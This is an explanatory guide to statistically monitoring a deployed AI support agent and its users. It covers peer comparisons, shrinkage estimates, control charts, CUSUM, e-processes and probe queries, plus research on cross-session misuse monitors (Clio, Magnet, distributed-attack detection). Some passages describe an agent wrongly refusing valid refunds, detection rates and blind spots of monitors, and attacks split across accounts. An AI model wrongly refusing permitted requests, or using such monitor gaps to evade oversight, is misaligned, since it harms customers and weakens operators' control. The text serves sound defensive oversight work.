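Poorer service for one group of shoppers is harder to find, because the group is usually spread over many companies. Suppose 5% of sessions are in Spanish, and a new version of the agent wrongly refuses a valid refund in 3% of them instead of the usual 1%. A typical company has about 12 Spanish sessions a week, so it gets one extra wrongful refusal a month. Across the whole deployment, wrongful refusals rise from 500 to 550 a week, an increase of a little over twice the usual chance variation. But among the 2,500 Spanish sessions they rise from 25 to 75, an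 increase of ten times the chance variation for that group. The operator will see the problem only if it compares languages as well as companies.

Data can also leak from one customer to another. Errico and colleagues mention a bug in software from the project-management company Asana that exposed data across customers' accounts. To detect such a leak, the operator has to check whose records were opened in each session, because counting them would not reveal it.

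### The customer's own past, its peers, or everyone

Credit-card fraud researchers have worked on this kind of comparison for decades. *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis* (Weston, Adams and colleagues, 2007) sets out three ways to judge a week's spending on a card. A bank can compare it with earlier weeks on the same card, with all other cards, or with a peer group of cards that behaved similarly in the past. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) describes an early version of peer group analysis by Bolton and Hand, which used 13 weeks of data to choose the peers. Bolton and Hand also suggested break point analysis, which looks for changes within a single account.

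For the support agent, the three yardsticks have different uses:

| Compared with | Works well for | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own past | A sudden change at one company | The fault was there from the start, or the business has changed |
| Similar companies | A fault that was there from the start, or a busy season that affects all of them | The group is badly chosen, or all its members share the fault |
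| All companies | Extreme cases, and new companies with no obvious peers | The company's business differs from most others |

Suppose 40 of the 200 companies sell clothes and have bad refunds in 0.80% of sessions, because disputes about fit and wear are hard to judge. The other 160 have an average rate of 0.30%, which gives 0.40% overall. A clothes shop at 0.80% has twice the overall rate but is normal for its peers. If a shop that sells phone chargers has been at 0.80% since it joined, comparing it with its own past won't reveal the problem, but comparing it with other companies will. A rate that is normal for the group can still reflect poor service. If the agent handles worn clothes badly everywhere, all 40 clothes shops have the same fault, and comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

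Poorly chosen peers can distort the comparison or hide a fault. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (2022) compares hospitals that treat similar patients. Each hospital's peer group includes only hospitals above a set level of similarity, so group sizes vary. With a fixed size, an unusual hospital would be compared with hospitals unlike it. The operator of the support agent could choose peers by product type, length of the return period and the requests shoppers make. It shouldn't use the refund rate, because a company with a fault would then be compared with other companies that have high rates, and would look normal.

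Faulty members also distort a group. If several clothes shops have the same broken setting, they raise the group's average and spread, which can make each of them look normal. Weston and colleagues therefore leave out accounts that have moved far from their own peers at the time of the comparison, keeping the 75% that are closest to theirs. They also measure how closely a group has followed an account over time, because some accounts have no good peers. Accounts with many transactions, for example, are unlikely to have useful peers among those with few. Their method doesn't test inactive accounts, so a long silence never raises an alarm. The support agent's operator should check for silence separately, because a company whose sessions drop to zero may have a broken connection.

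*Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2022) measured how much peer groups can reduce alerts. The researchers counted how many different machines each of 7,504 employees logged in to each hour. They fitted their models to 20 days of data and tested them on the next seven. A model with one expected rate for everyone flagged 1.10% of about 440,000 hourly observations. Giving each hour of the week its own rate reduced this to 0.70%, and peer groups alone had about the same effect. The best models used both, along with the login method, and flagged 0.57%.

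That is about half as many alerts, but nobody knew which logins were malicious, so the better models may also have missed more attacks. Groups taken from personnel records did almost as well as groups computed from behaviour (0.60% against 0.57%), so an operator can reasonably start with simple groups that it can explain to its customers.

### Estimating a rate from a few sessions

In a normal week, chance alone will give about 16 of the 200 companies three or more bad refunds, a rate of at least 1.2%, while about 73 will have none. Ranking the companies by last week's rate would therefore mostly rank them by luck. Chance affects the rates of small companies most. If the operator flags every rate above 1%, a company with 50 sessions a week is flagged after a single bad refund, which happens in 18% of normal weeks. A company with 2,000 sessions would need 21 bad refunds, which would almost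 never happen by chance.

The beta-binomial model corrects for this by pulling sparse results towards the average. It assumes that each company has its own true rate p and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this curve the prior, because it describes what the operator expects before it looks at the company's new data. Its height is proportional to

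pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹,

and its mean is a / (a + b). If the true rate is p, the chance of x bad refunds in n sessions is proportional to

pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

By Bayes' rule, the operator multiplies the two to get its updated view of p. The exponents add up, so the result is another beta distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + n − x in place of b. Its mean is

estimate = (a + x) / (a + b + n).

The prior therefore acts like a + b earlier sessions, of which a contained a bad refund. With a prior worth 1,000 sessions at 0.40%, a is 4 and b is 996. For a company with 250 sessions in a week, the estimate is (4 + x) / 1,250:

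| Bad refunds in 250 sessions | Raw rate | Estimate | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.32% | 0.1% to 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.1% to 0.8% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.56% | 0.2% to 1.0% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 1.12% | 0.6% to 1.8% |

An average company could easily have three bad refunds in a week, but ten bad refunds point to a real difference. The company's own data has a weight of n / (n + 1,000), where n is its number of sessions, so the weight is 20% after one week and 50% after four. If the operator has good peer groups, it can set the prior at the group's average. With the clothes shops' average of 0.80% as the prior, three bad refunds in 250 sessions give an estimate of 0.88%.

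The choice of 1,000 sessions depends on how much companies' true rates differ, which the operator can estimate from past data. An average company has four bad refunds over four weeks. If all companies had the same true rate, the variance of their counts (the average squared distance from the mean) would also be about four. Under this prior it would be about eight, because real differences add to the chance variation. A variance closer to four would mean that the companies are more alike than the prior assumes, and that the prior should have the weight of more than 1,000 sessions.

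Hawryluk and colleagues call this "borrowing strength", because the estimate for a unit with little data draws on data from the others. They warn that a poor grouping can harm the results. Shrinkage, as statisticians also call it, makes real faults look smaller even when the groups are good. The company that deleted its 30-day limit has a true rate of 4%, but its estimate will typically be 1.12% after one week and only 2.2% after four. The estimates are low because the prior describes ordinary differences between companies and doesn't account for a broken configuration.

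To decide whether to raise an alarm, the operator should therefore calculate how likely the count would be if nothing had gone wrong. If every company's true rate were exactly 0.40%, ten or more bad refunds in 250 sessions would happen by chance about once in nine million company-weeks. But some companies have consistently higher rates than others. The beta-binomial model accounts for these differences and gives a more realistic figure of about one in 60,000, which is still strong evidence that something has gone wrong.

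The same formula applies to a company's own past. If a company had 24 bad refunds in its last 3,000 sessions, its estimate is (4 + 24) / 4,000, or 0.70%. The operator can then expect 1.75 bad refunds in a week of 250 sessions, and can use the updated distribution as the prior for the next comparison.

### Two thousand comparisons a week

Suppose the operator tracks ten measures for each company, such as bad refunds, wrongful refusals, tool errors and cost. With 200 companies, that makes 2,000 comparisons a week. If the operator flags every result that would occur by chance only 1% of the time, it will get about 20 false alarms in a week when nothing is wrong. Counts of rare events, such as bad refunds, produce somewhat fewer because no whole-number cutoff corresponds to exactly 1%. When measures are related, as tool errors and cost often are, the average number of false alarms stays the same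 but they come in clusters.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of comparisons. For a 5% chance per week, each comparison has a threshold of 0.05 / 2,000, or 0.000025. A company would then be flagged only if it had at least ten bad refunds in a week, and even a company with a true rate of 4% would reach ten in only a little over half of all weeks.

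Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a less strict procedure in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It starts from p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing has changed. The operator takes these steps:

1. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate q, for example 10%.
2. Calculate a p-value for each of the N comparisons and sort them from smallest to largest.
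3. Give the p-value at rank k a limit of k × q / N. Here that is k × 0.00005.
4. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit.
5. Flag that result and all those with smaller p-values.

Suppose one week's five smallest p-values are as follows, and none of the other 1,995 is within its limit:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000016 | 0.00005 | Yes |
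| 2 | 0.00008 | 0.00010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00017 | 0.00015 | No |
| 4 | 0.00019 | 0.00020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.00062 | 0.00025 | No |

The operator flags the first four, and the third is included because a higher rank met its limit. Bonferroni would have flagged only the first. In a week when nothing is wrong, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of raising any alarm, whereas the simple threshold raises 20 false alarms.

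These guarantees hold if the p-values are correct and the comparisons are either independent or positively related in certain ways. An operator that ignores the differences between companies will get p-values that are too small, and the procedure can't correct that. The procedure also helps little when only one company has a fault, since the smallest p-value then has to meet a limit almost as strict as Bonferroni's. A company whose rate doubles from one bad refund a week to two will rarely be flagged in a single week under either method. After 12 weeks it will have about 24 bad refunds instead of 12, so the operator should repeat the comparison over a longer window.

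### New customers and seasonal ones

A new company has no past to compare with. The beta-binomial model starts its estimated rate at an average and moves it toward the company's own rate as data accumulates. It is better to take that average from the first weeks of companies that joined earlier, because established companies may behave differently from new ones. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) notes that people with their first credit card are usually cautious at first, while those who transfer a loan from another card are not. A new company may likewise spend its first week sending the support agent trick questions.

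No statistical method replaces a direct check when a company is new. If a fifth of sessions include a refund, a new company produces about 50 refunds in its first week, and someone can check them all against the company's policy in a day or two. Hawryluk and colleagues recommend their approach for new users, but they excluded anyone with fewer than ten observations in the first 20 days, so we can't tell from their results how well it works for the newest users.

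A seasonal company's recent history is often a poor guide to the current season. Suppose a ski shop has 50 sessions a week in July and 1,000 in January. At the usual rate, it would expect one bad refund every five weeks in July and four a week in January. A fixed limit of five bad refunds a week would be too high to be useful in July, and would raise a false alarm in more than a third of normal January weeks. The operator should instead multiply the expected rate by the number of sessions that week, and use a higher rate if the January cases are harder.

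The operator can compare a winter-sports shop's rate this January with its rate last January and with current rates at other winter-sports shops. If the rate doubles at all of them, the season or a shared fault is the likely cause. If it doubles at only one, the operator should look at that company's settings. Last January is only a rough guide, because it is a single example and may have included a sale or an unnoticed fault. Daily and weekly patterns are much easier to learn. Three weeks of data were enough for Hawryluk and colleagues to model the hours of the week.

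### Detecting misuse that spans many sessions

Most published evidence on misuse across sessions comes from AI companies that monitor their own models, and from simulations.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with its model Claude. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic. The software converts the descriptions into numerical vectors and groups similar ones. A model then gives each group a title and a summary, and arranges the groups into broader categories that analysts can explore. In a test with 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, against 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

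Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also found accounts that were reselling access to Claude. These successes don't show what share of such networks Clio finds. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a pattern is absent.

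*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method Anthropic developed for looking more closely at individual users. A model first condenses each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so a model can then write a report on a user's overall activity, classify its potential harm and cite typical interactions. The paper gives the example of a request to click a button on a website, which could be a routine test of the site or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Only the user's other requests show which it is.

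Human reviewers rated 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to judge harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on whole users highly reliable but give no figures for them. When a report looked harmful and reviewers agreed with it, they read the original interactions. This is a good check on false alarms but reveals little about harmful users whose reports looked fine. Unlike a fixed list of measures, the method can flag things nobody has specified. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions did not mention. For the support agent, 250 session summaries a week would fit into one report per company.

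Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) covers a large extortion operation, among other cases. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes dating apps in which Claude played invented people who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. In another case, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Comparing the key's use with the owner's past use seems well suited to catching such a theft, although the report doesn't say how Anthropic discovered it.

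The largest case involved illicit distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers without permission. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, at one point from over 3,500 accounts. It says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one at a time. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what kinds of misuse become visible across sessions and accounts, but not how much goes undetected.

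Simulations can measure this because the researchers know which users are attackers. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested detectors on 336 scenarios, each containing one user's sessions. For each user, Magnet lists the potentially harmful components that a model has produced, and it raises a flag once the list contains enough parts of a known type of attack. A detector that judged each session separately found 44.6% of the attacks, while Magnet found 75.0%. A third detector, which gave a model the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history, found 72.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from looking across sessions rather than from Magnet's particular method.

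The test set was split evenly between attacks and harmless use. Magnet's published scores imply that about 95% of its flags were correct and that it flagged about 3.6% of harmless users. If one user in 1,000 were an attacker, only about one flag in 50 would be correct. Magnet also needs experts to describe each type of attack in advance, and the researchers studied only two types.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, looked for cyberattacks divided among several accounts. Their monitor scores each request, groups it with similar requests from other accounts, and asks a language model to examine a group once enough suspicion has built up. They hid simulated attacks in ordinary traffic and compared the results with a monitor that sees one conversation at a time:

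| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Single conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single conversations | 55% | 1.47% |

About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the compute-intensive examination was rare. Both monitors did worse when harmless traffic increased. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, a monitor would flag about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations, and attacks in real traffic are probably much rarer than one in 100.

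### Surveillance and unequal suspicion

Customer profiles can help an operator find a company's broken settings, a group of shoppers who get worse service, and misuse that isn't visible in any single session. But the operator has to keep a lasting record of everyone, including people who have done nothing wrong, to find a few bad cases. Harmless sessions together can also reveal private details that no single one does, such as when a shopper was ill or short of money.

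Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find a system like Clio invasive, and that totals can reveal sensitive facts about a community without identifying anyone in it. Their main reply is that analysts don't need to see conversations. Clio prompts its model to leave out private details, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and uses another model to remove summaries that still contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in Clio's final summaries. These safeguards offer no mathematical guarantee, because Tamkin and colleagues found methods such as differential privacy difficult to apply to free text.

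The reply is weaker for enforcement. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets authorised staff trace results to individual accounts, because they can't act against an account they can't identify. Limits on who may look and for what purpose protect users instead. An operator can apply similar limits when monitoring the support agent. The operator needs only counts per company to find a company's broken settings. It needs profiles of individual shoppers only for fraud, and those profiles can be limited to refund claims and expire after a few months.

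The other objection is that profiles make some people more suspect than others for reasons they can't control. Suppose two shoppers have each reported damage in two of their last ten orders. People report damage in 2% of orders in the first shopper's neighbourhood and in 6% in the second's. If the operator uses the neighbourhood as the peer group, with a prior worth 50 orders, the estimates are (1 + 2) / 60 = 5.0% and (3 + 2) / 60 = 8.3%. With a threshold of 7%, only the second shopper comes under suspicion, although their own records are the same.

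Peer groups may well make such estimates more accurate on average, but the second shopper has no control over the neighbours, whose parcels may simply travel on a worse delivery route. For decisions about individuals, the operator should use the same prior for everyone and accept some loss of accuracy. This objection is much weaker for peer groups of companies, where an alert leads to a check of the settings.

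Monitoring can also place more suspicion on some groups than on others without using any profile. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to examine Anthropic's existing safety classifiers, they found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a job application and people who asked programming questions related to security. They were able to find this pattern because Clio compared groups of conversations. An operator that refuses to compare groups will not know whether its false alarms fall mainly on one of them. The comparison requires some information about group membership, but much of it, such as the language of the conversation, is already in the session.

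Even a fair system will accuse some innocent people. Bolton and Hand warn that any action that implies suspicion of an innocent customer damages the relationship. Anthropic does not act automatically on Clio's groups alone, and people review the users that hierarchical summarisation flags. But Anthropic may ask accounts that show signs of abuse to verify their identity, and it bans those that don't, which could shut out an honest user who lacks the right document. In the support agent's case, a flagged shopper's next claim could go to a member of staff, who asks for a photograph of the damage and can still approve the refund the same day.

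## Tracking the whole deployment over time

A new model version or a changed tool usually affects all of an operator's customers at once, but the effect on each may be far too small to notice. Adding up the customers' counts makes the effect visible, because chance variation grows more slowly than the total. A count of rare events that averages N typically varies by about √N, which is 1/√N of the total. One company averages 1 bad refund a week, give or take 1, while all 200 companies together average 200, give or take 14, or 7%. Over four weeks, the combined average is 800, give or take 28, or 3.5%.

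The longer window also delays the alert. Factory engineers had the same problem with defective parts, and the support agent's operator can use their methods.

### Control charts

According to the statistics handbook that includes NIST's *What is a Sequential Sampling Plan?*, Walter Shewhart proposed the general form of the control chart in the 1920s. The chart shows a measure over time, with a centre line at its normal average μ and limits at

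μ ± 3σ,

where σ is its standard deviation. For the support agent's weekly count, the limits are 200 ± 3 × 14.1, or about 158 and 242. If the number of sessions varies, the operator should plot the rate p instead, with limits at p ± 3√[p(1 − p)/n]. For 50,000 sessions at 0.40%, that gives 0.315% and 0.485%.

If nothing has changed and the measure follows a bell curve, it falls outside these limits with a probability of 0.27%, or about once in 370 checks. On average, one measure checked weekly gives a false alarm about every seven years, ten measures checked weekly give one about every 37 weeks, and one measure checked hourly gives one about every 15 days. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* explains that Shewhart chose three standard deviations as a practical balance between searching for causes that don't exist and missing ones that do.

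The figure of 370 is unreliable for small counts, because they don't follow a bell curve. In an example from NIST's handbook, a count that averages 0.8 exceeds its upper limit by chance in 0.9% of checks instead of about 0.1%. A control chart therefore suits the deployment's total much better than a single company's.

Control charts are also slow to reveal small changes. Suppose the average number of bad refunds rises by 10%, from 200 to 220 a week. The new average is still 1.6 standard deviations below the upper limit, so each week's count has only a 5.6% chance of crossing it. On average, the alarm comes after about 18 weeks and 360 extra bad refunds. Some engineers add rules that flag patterns, such as eight values in a row on the same side of the centre line. A common set of these rules detects small changes sooner, but according to NIST it also raises the false alarm rate to about one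 in 92 checks.

### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one week to the next. If xₜ is the count in week t, the operator calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − kσ)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds hσ. Subtracting kσ each week keeps the sum near zero while nothing has changed, and the max stops good weeks from building up credit that would hide a later fault. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k at half the shift the operator wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. For a shift of that size, no other chart with the same frequency of false alarms has a shorter average delay.

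With the common choice of k = 0.5 and h = 5, kσ is about 7 refunds and hσ about 71. The operator therefore adds each week's count minus 207 and raises an alarm above 71. In this invented series, the true average rises from 200 to 220 after the second week:

| Week | Bad refunds | Count minus 207 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 192 | −15 | 0 |
| 3 | 226 | 19 | 19 |
| 4 | 214 | 7 | 26 |
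| 5 | 231 | 24 | 50 |
| 6 | 209 | 2 | 52 |
| 7 | 222 | 15 | 67 |
| 8 | 218 | 11 | 78 |

No single week comes near the control chart's limit of 242, but six weeks after the rise, the sum passes 71. Six weeks is the average delay for a rise of this size. The sum was last at zero in week 2, so the operator should look for a cause around the start of week 3.

Figures from NIST and JMP, a maker of statistics software, show how the two methods compare. The percentages apply to the support agent's weekly total:

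| Rise in the average | In standard deviations | Weeks to an alarm, control chart | Weeks to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 3.5% | 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 7% | 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 11% | 1.5 | 15 | 6 |
| 14% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 21% | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The figure of 465 applies to a pair of sums, one for rises and one for falls. The sum for falls is useful because a drop in bad refunds may mean that the agent has stopped paying refunds altogether.

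An exponentially weighted moving average gives similar results. Each week, the operator adds, for example, 20% of the new count to 80% of the previous average. This average has a standard deviation of about 5 refunds, compared with 14 for the weekly count, so its three-sigma limits are about 186 and 214. A lasting rise to 220 refunds a week will usually push the average above the upper limit after about six weeks.

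A sensible arrangement is a control chart for daily counts and a CUSUM for weekly ones. The daily count averages 29, and the chart's upper limit is about 45. If a bad release doubled the rate, the count would exceed that limit on most days, so the operator would usually know within a day or two. The CUSUM would detect smaller changes, but it would take longer.

### Tests that stay valid when checked continually

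An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. An operator that tests each week's new data at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A CUSUM has a known average time between false alarms, but it will eventually raise one too. If an alarm automatically withdraws a new version from 200 companies, the operator may want a firm limit on the chance of ever raising a false one.

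A newer kind of test provides such a limit by treating evidence as winnings in a fair game. The operator starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the agent has become worse. If it hasn't, the bets don't make money on average, so the stake is unlikely ever to become large. Statisticians call the stake's value over time an e-process. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) explains that if the operator raises an alarm only when the stake reaches 1/α, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however often the operator checks. For α = 1%, the stake has to reach 100.

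To test for a rise in bad refunds from 0.40% to 0.44%, the operator multiplies the stake by

- 0.0044 / 0.0040 = 1.10 for each session with a bad refund, and
- 0.9956 / 0.9960 = 0.9996 for each session without one.

At a true rate of 0.40%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. A week with 220 bad refunds multiplies the stake by about 2.6, raising its natural logarithm by 0.97. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the expected detection time as log(1/α) divided by the average evidence per observation. Here that is 4.6 / 0.97, or about five weeks.

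This simple version is slow to detect a rise that follows a long normal period. A normal week with 200 bad refunds reduces the stake to about 39% of its value, so almost nothing is left after 20 normal weeks. If the rate then rose by 10%, the stake would take about 24 weeks to reach 100. The operator can start a new test with each release, accepting another 1% chance of a false alarm each time, or adjust the size of the bets based on recent results.

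Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses adjustable bets to solve a different problem. When a model judge's scores fall, either the system has become worse or the judge has changed. Li's monitor works as follows:

1. A low-cost judge scores every response, and a stronger judge scores a random 30%. For each topic and criterion, the monitor bets that quality has fallen.
2. At every fifth response, the stronger judge also rescores one of 200 old responses that people have already rated. A separate set of bets looks for changes in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings. The old responses never change, so only a change in the judge can move this gap.
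3. If the second test raises an alarm before the first, or within 300 responses after it, the monitor attributes the drift to the judge. Otherwise it attributes the drift to the system.

Li tested the monitor on two datasets of rated responses, with 60 runs per condition. When a newer model silently replaced the judge, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 on the other, and it never attributed the change to the system. However, the newer judge was more lenient, and the first test checks only for falling scores, so that test was unlikely to raise an alarm. Stricter scoring instructions were a harder case because they lowered the scores. The monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 10 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in none on the second.

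Li also tested what the paper calls the industry's default method, which repeats an ordinary test with every new observation. On the first dataset, it raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. A carefully calibrated relative of CUSUM rarely raised false alarms but detected the lenient judge in only 8% of runs. However, Li's monitor missed about a third of real declines in the system on the first dataset, and it cost 64% as much as having the stronger judge score everything.

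The support agent's operator could use 200 labelled sessions in the same way. A random sample would contain only about one bad refund, so the set should include many known violations and borderline cases. Even then, a small increase in the judge's false alarms would be hard to detect in 200 sessions, though it can badly distort the measured rate of a rare violation. Recording a numerical score from the judge instead of a yes or no would help, since the score can shift before any answer changes.

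### Why real counts vary more than the formula

So far we have assumed that the count varies only by chance, but real rates also change with sales, holidays and delivery problems. In *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, Laney describes control charts whose limits "hug" the average while the points scatter widely. Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion, and OpenAI also found it in its replay study.

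If the true rate typically varies by a fraction c of its average, the variance of the count is about

N + (cN)².

The second term has little effect on small counts but dominates large ones. With c = 15%, as assumed for the baseline, a single company's weekly count varies by 1.01 instead of 1, the support agent's total by 33 instead of 14, and that of an agent ten times as busy by about 300 instead of 45. *p’: Proportions with Large-Sample Correction* warns that with very large samples, the usual limits can become so narrow that every point falls outside them.

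With a true variation of 33, the support agent's count would fall outside the limits of 158 and 242 about one week in five, even when the agent was working normally. The continually valid test would also lose its guarantee, since an unusual week with 230 bad refunds would multiply the stake by seven. The correct limits would be about 100 and 300. Detecting a 10% rise would then take about 26 weeks on average with CUSUM, and more than two years with a control chart. The six weeks calculated above are therefore a best case.

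To measure the excess, the operator can compare the observed variation with what chance alone would produce:

φ = [Σ (observed − expected)² / expected] / (number of periods − number of fitted parameters).

A value near 1 means that chance explains the variation. For the support agent, φ would be about 5.5. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, calculated φ for self-driving test cars in California from monthly counts of how often each company's cars left autonomous mode, adjusted for miles driven. φ ranged from 1.09 for Cruise to 2.99 for Pony AI, with Waymo at 2.03. Under the simple formula, Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly, but once the researchers allowed for the excess variation, they could not distinguish the trend from zero.

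Laney's correction widens a control chart's limits by a factor calculated from the weekly rates. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* describes the calculation for a related chart. The operator converts each week's rate into standard deviations from the average, finds the average size of the change between neighbouring weeks and divides it by 1.128. The operator then multiplies the width of the limits by the result, which is about 1 if the rate varies only by chance and would be about 2.4 for the support agent.

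This correction can still be too small if neighbouring weeks resemble each other, for example because a sale lasts a month. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests allowing for such dependence by looking for departures from what would be expected given the preceding interactions. The operator must measure the normal spread with the same window it uses for monitoring. In a simulation of 17 agents, *Recursive Governance* found that a common way of setting thresholds used the wrong sample size and flagged about 90% of the normal agents in the highest risk tier.

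Widening the limits makes the monitor less sensitive, so it is better to explain some of the variation first. The mix of tasks is a good place to start.

### The mix-shift trap

The support agent issues most of its bad refunds in disputed returns, so its average rises when disputed returns become more common. When their share grows from 20% to 30% in January, the average rises from 0.40% to 0.55%, above the basic control limit of 0.485%, although the agent handles each kind of session exactly as before. A two-point change in the share of disputed returns moves the average by 7.5%, so ordinary changes in the mix may explain much of the weekly variation.

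The correction is to weight each task type by its share in the baseline instead of its current share. If wⱼ is the baseline share of type j and rⱼ its current rate, the adjusted rate is

R = Σ wⱼ × rⱼ.

Epidemiologists use the same method, which they call direct standardisation, to compare death rates between countries with older and younger populations. It gives the right answer for January and can also reveal a fault that the raw average hides:

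| Period | Share of disputed returns | Rate in disputed returns | Rate in other sessions | Raw average | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| January, no fault | 30% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.40% |
| Quiet month, faulty release | 14% | 2.0% | 0.125% | 0.39% | 0.50% |

In the quiet month, the agent is 25% worse at both kinds of session, but the raw average is slightly better than the baseline because there are fewer disputes.

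The operator should keep both figures, because the adjusted rate is better for judging whether the agent has changed, while the raw count shows how much damage it is doing. In January, companies do suffer 275 bad refunds a week instead of 200, so they may want more staff to check disputed cases.

Fixed weights adjust only for differences that the operator has recorded. If disputes shift from shoes to expensive electronics and both count as disputed returns, the rate for that type can rise even if the agent hasn't changed. A task missing from the baseline has no weight, so the operator has to track it separately. The adjusted rate also becomes less precise when a heavily weighted type becomes rare. If disputed returns fell to 1,000 a week but kept their 20% weight, the rate's standard error would nearly triple, from 0.028 to 0.080 points.

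Tracking each task type separately can also reveal a fault that affects only one type. Li simulated a decline that was limited to one topic and one criterion and that the low-cost judge could not detect. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, even when the stronger judge scored 30% of responses, but one that tracked each topic separately did, although it missed some cases.

### What can change the agent

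If the adjusted rate still rises, the agent itself may have changed, possibly because of its model or the equipment that runs the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that made Claude's responses worse in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The instructions or tools can also change while the model stays the same. In 2025, modified instructions reached users of Grok on the social network X in three incidents. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Pan, Hong and Xie give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. The technician then does the wrong thing, although no single component seems to have failed.

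An agent with a memory can also change as it stores notes from past sessions, even if nobody updates anything. For example, the support agent may note in March that a shopper was promised flexibility over a late return, then apply the note to every later purchase.

These causes often look different on a chart. A new model tends to produce a sudden jump at all companies, a broken tool affects only the sessions that use it, and memory should cause a gradual change. But a provider can introduce a new model in stages, which would also look gradual, so the operator needs a more direct test.

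### Fixed probe questions

A probe is a request that the operator sends again and again in exactly the same form. Live traffic changes with the season, but the probes don't, so a lasting change in the answers must come from the system that produces them. By sending probes to different parts of the agent, the operator can narrow down the cause:

| What has changed | Probes to the model alone | Test cases for the full agent, with empty memory | The same cases, with a copy of its current memory |
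|---|---|---|---|
| Only the traffic | Same | Same | Same |
| The model | Different | Usually different | Usually different |
| Instructions or tools | Same | Different | Different |
| Accumulated memory | Same | Same | Different |

For the first column, the operator can use the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token before it chooses one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log-probabilities. These contain much more information than the chosen token, because they can shift long before the model's answer changes.

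Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. The log-probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests, partly because the provider processes each request together with others. The researchers therefore repeat the request, average the log-probability of each token, and compare two periods using

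S = average over all tokens of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|.

They test whether S is larger than chance would produce by randomly reassigning the responses to the two periods many times and recalculating S each time.

In laboratory tests on 290 slightly modified versions of five small models, the method achieved an AUC of about 92%. Comparing answers to algebra questions achieved 88%, and comparing longer pieces of text achieved 67%. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly probes for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two methods.

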